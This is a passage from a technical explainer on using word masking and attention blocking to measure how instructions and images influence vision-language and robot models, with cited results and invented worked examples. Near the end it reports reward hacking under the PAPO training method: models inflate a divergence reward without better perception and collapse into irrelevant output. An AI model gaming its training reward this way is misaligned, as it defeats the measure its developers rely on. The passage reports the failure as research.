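Masking more words does not always lower the probability of the original answer further. Deleting both "not" and "red" leaves "Name the cup that is", which favours neither cup. The probability of "blue" would then be about 0.45, a drop of 0.69 in log-probability, compared with 2.71 from deleting "not" alone. The shape of a curve of influence against masking rate can therefore have little to do with how much information was removed.

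### Is the score inflated?

If deleting "not" flips the answer, then "not" influenced the answer, and the drop of 2.71 correctly measures the effect of that deletion on the model. Random masking therefore doesn't inflate the instruction's influence just because some masks ruin the request. The problem is reading the average of 0.56 as a measure of something other than the effect of masking.

The average effect of masking a word depends on how many unimportant words surround the decisive ones, so it doesn't measure the instruction's overall influence. "Please name the cup that is not red, thank you" has three more words. If masking each of them also has an effect of 0.02, the average falls from 0.56 to 0.40, although the request and the model's response are the same.

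The average also doesn't measure sensitivity to ordinary rewording, because users rephrase their questions but seldom drop "not" by accident. A model could answer "blue" to every sensible paraphrase and still have a drop of 2.71 when "not" is masked. It should have a drop, since the same answer with and without "not" would be wrong for one of the two requests.

Some researchers therefore consider a large drop a good result. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) presents a training method meant to make models more sensitive to the question. To test it, the researchers masked the first noun in each question and counted how often a model answered the full question correctly but became less confident in that answer without the noun. They considered a higher count better, though some of the drops in confidence may be reactions to the mask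 token itself.

A large text score does not prove that text dominates the image, and assuming it does is the most consequential misreading. Deleting "not" changes the answer from "blue" to "red", but the model needs the picture for both answers, because the picture supplies the cups' colours and the instruction selects one of them. A large effect from changing the instruction is therefore weak evidence of how much the model used the picture.

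In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) hid either the object words in the directions or the corresponding objects in the photographs. For six indoor navigation models, hiding the words lowered success by 20 to 48% relative to unmasked runs, while hiding the objects lowered it by 5 to 24%. They concluded that the models attend unevenly to vision and text.

However, masking the word "sofa" removes part of the route from the directions, while masking the sofa in the photographs leaves the written route intact and the walls, doors and other furniture visible. When the researchers hid all visible objects except walls, floors and ceilings, success fell by 30 to 67%, and four of the six models lost more than they had when the object words were masked. The apparent balance between words and images therefore depends on how much of each the experimenter hides.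 *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2024) gives another reason for caution, because masking the words hurt robot models' performance more than masking the pictured objects did, yet nonsense text caused no comparable drop.

### When the model guesses the hidden word

Masking can also understate influence, because the model may infer a hidden word from the rest of the input. In the cup example, hiding "cup" leaves "Name the … that is not red". The picture shows two cups on a table, so "cup" is a reasonable guess. If the model guesses it, the probability of "blue" barely falls, even though the model read "cup" in the normal run.

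Bitton and colleagues measured how often LXMERT recovered masked words in about 214,000 sentences. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the model's five most probable predictions.

| Hidden tokens | Recovered with the image | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 89% | 78% |
| Stop-words and punctuation | 98% | 96% |
| Content words | 76% | 56% |

Stop-words (common words such as "the" and "of") and punctuation marks make up 45 to 50% of the tokens that random masking hides in typical caption data, and the model can almost always restore them. The image helps mainly with content words. For example, in "A person performs a stunt jump on a …", LXMERT's first guess was "motorcycle" with the image and "building" without it.

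Stop-words are still not safe to ignore in an instruction, despite these figures. One of the lists Bitton and colleagues used, from the NLTK software library, includes "not". People writing captions seldom mention what a picture does not show, so a high recovery rate for stop-words in captions is little evidence of how well a model would restore "not" in a request.

Models can also often guess a masked verb, even without the image. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, masked the verb in short captions such as "A girl sitting on grass" and tested LXMERT and three other models from the same period. The verb was among the models' first five guesses in about 74% of captions, and in 60 to 63% when the whole image was masked. Plain BERT, which had not trained on captions, reached 36%. Much of the recovery therefore came from familiarity with typical captions.

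With longer captions written by people, the models recovered 80 to 81% of verbs with the image and 73 to 76% without it, and BERT's rate rose to 59%. More surrounding text makes a hidden word easier to guess. A word in a long instruction could therefore get a lower score than the same word in a short one, even if the model relies on it equally in both.

All these models were trained to fill gaps. A model that generates text from left to right has had little such training, and a model could include the missing word among five guesses and still not act on it. Recovery rates therefore measure how much information the context contains, not how much of it a given model would use to carry out a damaged instruction.

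Older tests on questions about pictures come closer to that. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports that a network given an empty question kept 44% of its original accuracy. With every word removed except "color", it kept more than half. The researchers attribute the empty-question result to the image, but the network may also have relied on common answers, which a model can learn without looking at either input. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) reports that one network had settled on its final answer after the first half of the question in 40% of cases. Masking a word in the second half of those questions might well have no effect, but that may be as much because the questions are guessable as because the model ignores the rest.

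Training can teach a model to compensate for masked words. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, masking direction words such as "left" and "stop" lowered the task completion of three outdoor navigation models by 45 to 90%. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) describes a similar test in which the direction words were missing during training too. Performance dropped but stayed high. These researchers believe that their model learned to infer directions from redundancies in the text. That is plausible, but the difference between the results can't be attributed to inference alone, because training also made the model familiar with text that lacked these words, and the two studies used different models.

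### Which words matter most

Studies rank the importance of different kinds of words differently, partly because they measure different things. In the 2016 study of question answering, dropping words such as "what" and "which" changed the most answers, and dropping pronouns changed the fewest. *Towards Transparent AI Systems* (2016) also found question words most important, followed by adjectives and nouns. *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering* (2022) ranked nouns first, then prepositions and pronouns.

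In that last study, the researchers dropped one class of words, so that "what is the girl holding?" became "what is the holding?", and compared the model's attention over the image with people's. Both rankings can be right, because nouns indicate which part of the image matters, whereas "what" or "how many" indicates what kind of answer is needed.

The number of words in each class also matters. Hahn and colleagues masked whole classes of words in the navigation directions. The table shows success rates and each class's share of the words in the dataset.

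| Masked words | Share of words | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent-VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns | 28% | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| Verbs | 12% | 55.8% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Adjectives | 5% | 55.8% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| Spatial words | 13% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 49.6% |

Masking nouns lowered performance the most in all three models, but it also hid the most words. In Recurrent-VLN-BERT, masking nouns lowered performance by 18.8 points and masking spatial words lowered it by 13.1. There are less than half as many spatial words as nouns, so spatial words mattered more relative to their number. In VLN-BERT, masking spatial words lowered performance by only 0.3 points, so they mattered less than nouns even after adjusting for their number. Hahn and colleagues suspect that models given a complete path can simply match the nouns to objects along it.

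More recent work leaves the request intact by blocking attention instead of removing words. *From Vision to Language* applies this to Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which had to choose between a correct Italian description of a video and one with a small error. The researchers blocked attention from selected words in the two descriptions to the video and measured how the probability of each description changed. Nouns were consistently among the most affected words. In LLaVA-OneVision, the largest drops often came from the few words that distinguished the two descriptions, such as "on a carpet" and "on a path". Verbs mattered more when the descriptions differed in the order of events. This method shows which words take up visual information, but a word such as "not" could be decisive without taking up any.

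Unequal weights may also reflect position, since some models may favour words near the end of a prompt. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) tested this with instructions that specify which modality a model should follow. Cutting the attention links between the modality cues and the words that specify the modality greatly reduced the model's ability to follow the right one, while cutting the links to words about the output format had little effect. The pattern remained when the researchers swapped the positions of the two groups of words, and when they added a longer general prompt.

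The nouns in an instruction can also help save computation by guiding which image tokens to discard. *Instruction-Guided Cross-Modal Clustering for Training-Free Visual Token Pruning in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these nouns "semantic anchors". Its method keeps some image tokens that matter to the picture as a whole, groups the rest around the nouns they most resemble, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each group. With 94.4% of the image tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5-7B retained about 90% of its accuracy across ten benchmarks.

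This result supports using nouns to find the relevant parts of an image, but it does not show that nouns influence the answer most. The evidence for anchors comes from an analysis of which words best predict the visual features, with examples such as "dog" and "wooden bench". The researchers compared their method with random selection and selection by the visual encoder's attention, but not with grouping around verbs or randomly chosen words. For the cup instruction, the method would group image tokens around "cup", which would help to keep both cups, but the choice between them depends on "not" and "red".

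A word's class may not predict at all how much the word matters in a particular instruction. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* found that nearly identical text-only queries differed extremely in which tokens affected accuracy. If removing the same token changes the meaning of two such queries in the same way, that change cannot explain why accuracy drops sharply for only one of them.

### Random masks compared with chosen words

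Few studies compare random masking with masking chosen words to measure influence in multimodal models, and none seems to compare random, content-word and phrase-level masking on the same current model. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They masked all object words or all direction words in the instructions, then masked the same number of randomly chosen words and averaged the results of five random runs. The table shows the relative change in success for indoor models and in task completion for outdoor models.

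| Model | Object words | Same number at random | Direction words | Same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop (indoor) | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| FAST (indoor) | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| VLN↻BERT (indoor) | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT (indoor) | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL (indoor) | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT (indoor) | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
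| RCONCAT (outdoor) | −34% | −44% | −73% | −22% |
| ARC (outdoor) | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |
| VLN-Transformer (outdoor) | −6% | −15% | −45% | −8% |

Masking either class of words lowered the indoor models' performance more than masking random words did, but masking object words lowered the outdoor models' performance less than random masking did. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the outdoor models make poor use of object words, perhaps because their image features are weak.

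The hit-rate calculation helps explain the outdoor result. An average outdoor instruction has about 93 words, including 16 object words and 6 direction words. Hiding 16 words at random hides at least one direction word in roughly two thirds of draws, whereas hiding the object words leaves most or all of the direction words visible. Since these models depend heavily on directions, the random masks often remove words that matter more than the object words. The random score therefore combines masks that hurt performance a little with masks that hurt it a lot, so it does not measure the effect of hiding 16 unimportant words.

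Direct comparisons of masking strategies are more common in research on training, where the aim is to find which masks teach a model more. Bitton and colleagues trained LXMERT with different strategies and found that masking one object word per sentence gave better results on later tasks than masking 15% of tokens at random, especially with little data. *Global and Local Semantic Completion Learning for Vision-Language Pre-training* (2023), however, reports that random masking worked better for its own method than masking only nouns and verbs, possibly because sentences contain too few of them. A mask that is good for training can still be a poor way to measure influence.

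### Removing whole phrases

Masking a complete phrase can avoid some accidental reversals. If the experimenter masks "that is not red" as a unit, "Name the cup" remains, which is vague but isn't a request for the red cup. However, the score then applies to the whole phrase and can't be divided between "not" and "red".

In *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021) gave CLIP, which scores how well a text matches a picture, two correct captions for each picture. One listed objects, such as a baseball player and a crowd, and the other named the scene, such as a baseball field. The researchers removed noun phrases from the object caption in every combination that left at least one noun phrase, along with any verb phrases left dangling.

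On one dataset, CLIP preferred the complete object caption to the scene caption in 95.7% of cases, but the shortened object caption in only 67.2%. On a second dataset, the preference fell from 55.6% to 22.0%. To check whether broken grammar caused the drop, the researchers scored the shortened captions with an automatic measure of grammaticality. Its scores barely correlated with CLIP's ($r = 0.1$), which suggests that grammar had little effect.

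But the repairs were imperfect. The procedure turned "A man rides a motorcycle on a road through a grassy, hilly area" into "a motorcycle on a road", which is still true of the picture. It also produced "a motorcycle a grassy, hilly area", which is ungrammatical, and "A man rides a road", which is grammatical but absurd. A grammar check can't detect the change of meaning in the last caption.

Removing phrases also shortens a caption, and Cafagna and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP might give higher scores to longer or more informative text. They therefore compared single words, such as "road" for the scene and "motorbike" for an object, and CLIP scored the scene word higher in 63% of cases. This controls for length when comparing scenes with objects, but it does not show how much of the earlier shift came from shortening the captions. Removing an equally long phrase that mentions no object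 would test that more directly.

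## When instruction tokens carry image information

The first premise of a masking test is that a mask removes only a token's content. In a multimodal model, that content can include information from the image, because instruction tokens that follow the image can pick up this information and pass it on to the answer. If masking "cup" in the instruction makes the answer "blue" less likely, the model may have lost the word, some visual information, or both.

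### Why the order of image and text matters

In a model with causal attention, input order determines which tokens can carry information from the other modality. Some models instead use a bidirectional prefix, in which all image and instruction tokens can attend to one another.

| Input | Instruction tokens can read the image | Image tokens can read the instruction | What deleting an instruction token can remove |
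|---|---|---|---|
| Image first, causal | Yes | No | The word and the image information it has gathered |
| Instruction first, causal | No | Yes | The word and its effect on the image tokens |
| Bidirectional prefix | Yes | Yes | All of these |

The software can change this order without the experimenter noticing. *From Vision to Language* needed the text before the video to test whether video tokens take in information from text. This worked for Qwen2.5-VL, but LLaVA-OneVision's chat template always moved the video back to the front. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking information flow from the text to the video tokens had a weaker effect than blocking flow from the video to the text in the usual order. The unusual prompt may partly explain the difference.

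### Closing one route at a time

Attention blocking can separate the word from the image information it carries, because it leaves every token in place. The experimenter chooses a set of tokens $Q$ that may no longer read, a set $K$ that they may no longer read from, and a set of layers $W$. In each of those layers, the software hides $K$ as an attention mask would, but only from $Q$:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in Q \text{ and } j \in K, \\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

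In the cup example, information about the cups can reach the marker at the end directly or through the instruction tokens. To block the second route, the experimenter sets $Q$ to the instruction tokens and $K$ to the image tokens in all layers. The seven instruction words remain in the input, and the marker can still attend to them and to the image. The example's results are invented.

| Tokens that cannot read the image | Probability of "blue" | Drop in log-probability |
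|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 |
| The marker | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| The instruction tokens | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.30 | 1.10 |

The last row gives the image's total effect, equivalent to deleting the image tokens while keeping the other positions fixed. The two rows above it give the effect of closing each route separately, and these add up to only 0.65. Each route can partly replace the other, so closing one at a time understates their combined effect.

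To find out why deleting instruction words lowers the probability of "blue", the experimenter can run a second test that keeps the words but blocks attention from all the instruction tokens to the image. If blocking has little effect, the drop from deletion more likely comes from losing the words themselves. If it has a large effect, the drop may come partly from losing image information that the deleted tokens carried. Subtracting one effect from the other would not give the exact share of each cause, because the effects can overlap.

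Blocking a single word is less conclusive. If only "red" is prevented from attending to the image, it can still attend to "cup", which may already contain information about the image. So "red" may have carried image information in the normal run even if blocking it has little effect.

### Where the information gathers

*Instruction Anchor* studies cases in which a picture and a text passage support different answers, and the instruction specifies which one to follow. For example, the picture might show a blue cup that the passage describes as green. The researchers blocked attention between groups of tokens in three neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

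The score considers only words for the two competing answers, with up to ten variants of each. Their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and the score is the KL divergence between the normal and blocked runs, with a minus sign if the block favours the wrong answer. With one word for each answer, if blocking changed the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.60 and the wrong answer's from 0.10 to 0.40, the score would be about −0.23. This method excludes unrelated changes in wording, but it also misses some damage. If a block made both answers ten times less likely, the score would be zero.

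Blocking the instruction tokens from attending to the picture or passage shifted the models clearly towards the wrong answer, while blocking the generated tokens from attending to them directly made little difference. When the model was supposed to follow the picture, blocking the passage's tokens from attending to the picture had a much smaller effect than blocking the instruction tokens, so the information did not simply gather in any text that followed it.

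The researchers also looked for the answer in the instruction tokens using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers. In early layers, the instruction tokens favoured the correct source about half the time, no better than chance. In deep layers, they favoured it in over 95% of the cases where the model went on to answer correctly. The answer can therefore be read from these tokens in deep layers, though this doesn't show that the model uses it.

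To test whether the instruction tokens carry information from the picture and the passage, the researchers blocked the generated tokens from attending to them in the deep layers. The models then followed the specified source much less often. However, this also blocks access to the request to follow the picture or the passage. Blocking the instruction tokens from attending to the picture and the passage gives better evidence, because the generated tokens can still attend to the request.

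A small number of attention heads seem to select the source. The researchers ranked the heads in the deep layers by how strongly their output at the instruction tokens favoured the specified source. They zeroed the output of the top 40, about 5% of all heads, at those positions. In cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the text as instructed, this reduced the rate at which it did so by about 60 percentage points. Zeroing 40 random heads had little effect. Amplifying the top 30 heads made the model follow the right source in up to about 60% of the cases where it had originally followed the wrong one.

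The researchers chose the first group from cases the model got right and the second from cases it got wrong. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the first score or raise the second, so the comparison with random heads is essential. The evidence that other abilities survive is slightly weaker than the 5% figure suggests, because those tests blocked at most 30 heads. Blocking 30 heads hardly changed accuracy on questions about text in pictures, but it lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68.3% to 66.9%.

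*From Vision to Language* found that the task instruction carried little visual information when the prompt also contained possible answers. The prompt consisted of a video, the instruction "Choose the correct description" and two descriptions. In each test, the researchers blocked attention from one part of the text to the video in all layers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for descriptions that differed in a spatial relation or a cause.

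| Text that could not read the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instruction | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Description A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Description B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| All of the user's text | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Answer | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Removing the video altogether lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 67% to 54% on the spatial questions and from 81% to 62% on the causal ones. Preventing the user's text tokens from attending to the video therefore removed most of the accuracy gained from the video, even though the answer tokens could still attend to it directly.

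The scoring method may favour the route through instruction tokens. The researchers used teacher forcing with each description as the answer, so every answer repeated words from the prompt that could already have taken up information from the video.

The two studies are compatible if image information gathers in the words that specify what to look for. With the instruction "Choose the correct description", only the descriptions mention what is in the video. In "Name the cup that is not red", the same few words state the task and mention the objects, so masking them is especially likely to remove both the task and the image information.

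Results were less regular for questions about the order of events. In LLaVA-OneVision, blocking either description alone lowered accuracy by less than one point, while blocking all of the user's text lowered it by 10.6 points. The model may have been able to use one description when the other was blocked. But it was right only 44% of the time even with the full video, partly because it favoured certain time words, so these drops are hard to interpret.

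Both studies also try to locate the effect in particular layers. *Instruction Anchor* blocks a few layers at a time, which can show where the reading matters. *From Vision to Language* blocks every layer at once and then applies the logit lens. A change in a late layer of such a run shows where the loss becomes visible, but the missing information might normally have entered in a much earlier layer.

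### Blocks during a longer answer

When a model writes several words, an experimenter must also choose when to block tokens. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) gave models a photograph of a fruit, an unrelated mathematics puzzle in text, and an instruction to name the fruit and then answer the puzzle.

The experiment compared two ways of blocking the image while the model wrote the fruit's name. In the first, called lazy blocking, only the token producing the name is blocked from reading the image, so information can still arrive through the instruction or the words already written. Total blocking prevents this by stopping every token after the image from reading it. The table shows how often the models named the correct fruit.

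| Model | No block | Lazy block | Total block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1% | 6.4% | 31.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

In both 7B models, total blocking lowered accuracy by a further 18 points, which fits the idea that other tokens had been carrying information about the fruit. But lazy blocking already caused a large loss, so the direct route mattered much more here than in the two studies above. This may be because the route depends on the task, as Salazar and colleagues found, and naming a fruit from a photograph is a different task from choosing between two descriptions already in the prompt.

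The effect of blocking the image depended heavily on timing. Completely blocking it while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy, and raised it by up to 6.1 points. Blocking it one word later caused the losses in the table. An experimenter who blocked the image only during the introductory words would wrongly conclude that it was unimportant.

Instruction tokens also tell the model what to do, so blocking them can remove a request as well as image information. Gupta and colleagues had noticed that attention to the instruction rose when the models finished naming the fruit and moved on to the puzzle, so they blocked the instruction at that point. The share of runs in which the model answered the puzzle, correctly or not, fell from 83.9% to 0.2% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B and from 84.2% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 3B. Both models still named the fruit as accurately as before.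 The photograph was irrelevant to the puzzle, so the models most likely lost the request for a second answer rather than visual evidence.

### When two routes have opposite effects

In a robot model, the same instruction can affect the result in opposite ways through different routes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. After training, they often reach for where an object used to be.

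The main tests ran the model $\pi_{0.5}$ in a simulator. Its image and instruction tokens form a prefix with bidirectional attention, and separate action tokens attend to both. An object's name can therefore affect the robot's movement by two routes. In the first, which the researchers call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the name and action tokens attend to those image tokens. In the second, action tokens attend to the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in every layer and recorded where the robot's gripper first closed.

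The researchers swapped the requested object with another one and ran 200 trials per condition. They did not count a grip as successful if the object had moved to a place where the robot had learned to pick up something else, because habit could explain it.

| Blocked route | Grips on the moved object | Grips at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Through the image tokens | 0 | 112 |
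| Directly from the instruction | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

The route through the image tokens helped the robot find the moved object, while the direct route drew it towards the old place. An experimenter who masked the whole instruction would measure the two effects together and could miss both. When Zhang and colleagues amplified the effect of the whole instruction on a task with a can of alphabet soup, successful grips fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, apparently because this also drew the robot more strongly towards the old place.

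The opposing effects did not show in the original scenes, where the object was in its familiar place, because both routes led the robot to that place. Either route alone was usually enough. With the direct route blocked, the robot still gripped the right object in 199 of 200 trials. In a repeat of the experiment, with the route through the image tokens blocked, it did so in 213 of 250.

Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of successful grips, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object barely changed, so attention weights would not have revealed the route's effect.

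The researchers checked that each block closed the intended route. When they blocked the route through the image tokens, reordering the instruction's words did not change anything that other tokens could read from the image tokens. When they blocked the direct route, replacing the information that the action tokens would have read from the instruction did not change the planned movement. The same replacement did change the movement when the route was open.

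These checks do not make the routes independent. In a bidirectional prefix, the instruction tokens have already attended to the image, so the direct route can carry image information too. The image itself may also cause the robot to move towards a familiar place.

### Side effects and detours

Blocking puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, in which instruction tokens cannot attend to the image but later tokens can. It also increases the attention that the blocked tokens give to everything else. If "cup" gives 60% of its attention to the image in some head, blocking the image multiplies its other weights in that head by 2.5.

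Gupta and colleagues found that under total blocking, LLaVA-OneVision 7B often guessed a common fruit such as an apple or a banana. The 0.5B model often used a word from the puzzle instead, as in "fruit in the image is money", and Qwen2.5-VL 7B often answered that there was no fruit. The 0.5B model borrowed words or said there was no fruit more often under lazy blocking than under total blocking, which explains why lazy blocking hurt it more despite closing fewer routes. The size of the drop therefore reflects both how much information a model lost and how it responds to the loss.

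Blocking a token can even improve performance. When Gupta and colleagues blocked the first token of the prompt, a formatting marker with no information about the fruit, LLaVA-OneVision 7B's accuracy on the fruits rose from 64.9% to 71.1%. The marker had been receiving a lot of attention, and blocking it redistributed that attention. A change in performance therefore doesn't always mean that useful content was lost.

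However, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, found that blocking attention does not always disrupt a model. They ranked the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B by the attention between them and the text, then blocked the text tokens' attention to some of them. Blocking the lowest-ranked 90% had little effect, but blocking the highest-ranked 10% cut accuracy on questions about text in pictures by more than half. The number of blocked links alone cannot explain this difference.

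They also tried many blocks on each picture and counted a question as correct if any block produced the right answer. On a set of questions about everyday scenes, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.6%. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because some blocks would produce the right answer by chance.

Information from the blocked image tokens can also reach the text through other image tokens, which could still read the blocked ones in these tests.

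Letting the blocked tokens read a normal substitute can help show whether blocking changes the output by removing information or by leaving an unfamiliar gap. In the soup task, Zhang and colleagues let the action tokens read an instruction for another object while the image tokens still read the original one. Grips at the soup's old place fell from 29 to 9 out of 50, the same drop as when the action tokens could read no instruction, so the unfamiliar gap probably didn't cause it. But the substitute can have its own effect. When the requested object was orange juice, the substitute instruction drew 16 of 50 grips to the usual place of the object it named.

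Even when a block stops the action tokens from attending to the instruction, their position numbers still depend on its length, because they come after it. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in one task by changing the instruction's length by one token while the direct route was blocked. The median change in the planned movement was about 0.007 on the model's normalised scale, and the largest was 0.019. No change reached a tenth of the largest value in the plan. These changes are too small to explain the difference between 29 and 64 successful grips, but they show that the block did not remove every effect of the instruction.

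## Masking parts of the image

Hiding part of a picture leaves the request intact, but hiding the same share of patches and of words is not necessarily a fair way to compare their effects. The evidence for an answer is often spread over many patches, while a single word in an instruction can contain a decisive piece of information.

### Equal rates, unequal losses

Suppose the blue cup covers 40 patches, and a mask hides each patch independently with a probability of 60%. The cup disappears completely only if the mask hides all 40 patches:

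$$0.6^{40} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

If each patch is masked independently with a probability of 60%, all of the cup's patches are masked together about once in a billion draws. On average, 16 of them stay visible, and fewer than five stay visible in only about 3 of every 100,000 draws. At the same rate, the word "not" in the instruction is masked in 60% of draws, and at least one of the three decisive words "cup", "not" and "red" is masked in $1 - 0.4^3$, or 94%, of draws.

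One or two visible patches may be enough to show that the cup is blue, so the model can usually still answer from a masked image. It rarely has the full request when the instruction is masked. A larger drop from masking the text would therefore partly reflect how pictures and sentences store information, regardless of which input the model relied on. A modality share calculated from these masks would have the same bias.

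The chance that a mask hides an entire object depends on the object's size and the mask's shape. A single connected block covering 60% of the image will often hide all of an object such as a cup. If the mask hides each patch independently, that chance falls quickly as the object gets larger.

| Patches covered by the object | Chance that a 60% mask hides all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
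| 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 40 | about 1 in 750 million |

### Details as fragile as words

Masking can hide some visual evidence as easily as it hides a word. A digit labeling a triangle's side may fit into one patch, so a 60% mask hides it as often as it hides the word "not". Hiding part of a symbol can also make it misleading, because an 8 without its upper right stroke looks like a 6.

Counts are also fragile because every object matters. If a picture shows ten coins that cover four patches each, masking 60% of the patches at random completely hides at least one coin about 75% of the time. The model can still detect coins, but it may no longer be able to count them all.

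*ResVision* (2026) reports that, even in an unmasked image, narrow gaps and small symbols can fade when a model's encoder compresses them together with the texture around them. The model may then have little evidence of these details, so masking even a few pixels can have a large effect.

An experimenter can test whether the location of hidden image tokens matters by hiding the same number of tokens in different places. *Find the Fungible* (2026) uses this method on questions about text in photographs and documents. It hides the image tokens that cover the answer text in one run and an equal number that cover other text in another, then compares how improbable the correct answer becomes in each run.

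### Visual dependency during training

Researchers also mask images while they train models. They want to find out which words of a response depend on the picture, so that training can concentrate on them. The usual measure is visual dependency, the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the true image $I$ and with a masked image $I'$:

$$S_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,p(\cdot \mid I, q, o_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid I', q, o_{<t})\,\big),$$

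where $q$ is the question and $o_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Both predictions use the response written with the true image, as in teacher forcing.

In the response "The cups are red and blue, so the answer is blue", again with invented numbers, the model gives the first "blue" a probability of 0.95 with the true picture and 0.30 with the masked one. If we treat all other words as one outcome, the dependency is about 0.96. For the second "blue", the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.95, and the dependency is about 0.01. The second score is low because the colours appear earlier in the fixed response.

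The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each question, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. In GRPO, a widely used method, each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other responses less likely. DAPO, a later variant, samples questions and limits updates differently. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so a length read from a diagram gets the same advantage as the word "the".

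### PAPO

This kind of training rewards a correct answer even if the model misread the picture. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 errors made by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, therefore adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model when its predictions with the true image differ greatly from those with a masked copy. PAPO masks the image by blackening each patch of 14 × 14 pixels with a probability of 60%.

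PAPO estimates the divergence from the probability of the written token alone, as $r - \ln r - 1$. This estimates the KL divergence above if $r$ is the token's probability with the masked image divided by its probability with the true one. *PEAR* (2026), a later method that removes the image altogether, defines $r$ this way, but the PAPO paper prints the inverse ratio. For a token whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.09, the first version gives 1.4 and the second gives 6.7. The two versions measure different quantities, but both are zero when the mask makes no difference, so either can push training in the intended direction.

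The table shows average accuracy on the researchers' benchmarks, in percent.

| Model and training method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 |

The largest gain, 8.2 points, has less to do with perception than it seems, because the 7B model's training with DAPO collapsed in its later stages, which lowered the baseline. Adding only a penalty on uncertain predictions raised the baseline to 62.3%, 0.9 points below PAPO. Dropping GRPO's penalty for diverging from the original model raised the 7B baseline to 61.3%, and PAPO reached 61.5% under the same conditions. PAPO had a clearer advantage with the 3B model in that test, scoring 53.2% against the baseline's 50.2%.

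Wang and colleagues also compared random masking with semantic-aware masking, in which they used DINOv2, a separate vision model, to find the patches that receive the most attention from other patches, and blackened the top 60%. This usually hides the main objects, whereas random masking leaves parts of them visible. Random masking gave better training results. Masking rates of 60 to 80% worked best, while a completely black image gave the 3B model an average of only 48.5%.

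The researchers suspect that hiding whole objects teaches the model to attend to everything indiscriminately, but their evidence is thin. Attention was slightly more spread out after random masking in most comparisons, but the differences were tiny, and one average showed the opposite. On questions that only the model trained with random masks answered correctly, the other model's errors were mostly perceptual. Perceptual errors were already the most common kind, so this doesn't explain much about the masks.

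The model can also increase the divergence without perceiving more, which Wang and colleagues call hacking. With too much weight on the divergence term, the 3B model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% without PAPO. A collapsed 7B model wrote irrelevant text and numbers, and its divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token as that of a model trained with GRPO. Larger models collapsed more easily, and a fully black image sped up the collapse. To prevent collapse, Wang and colleagues penalise uncertainty in the model's predictions with both the original and the masked image.

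### VPPO

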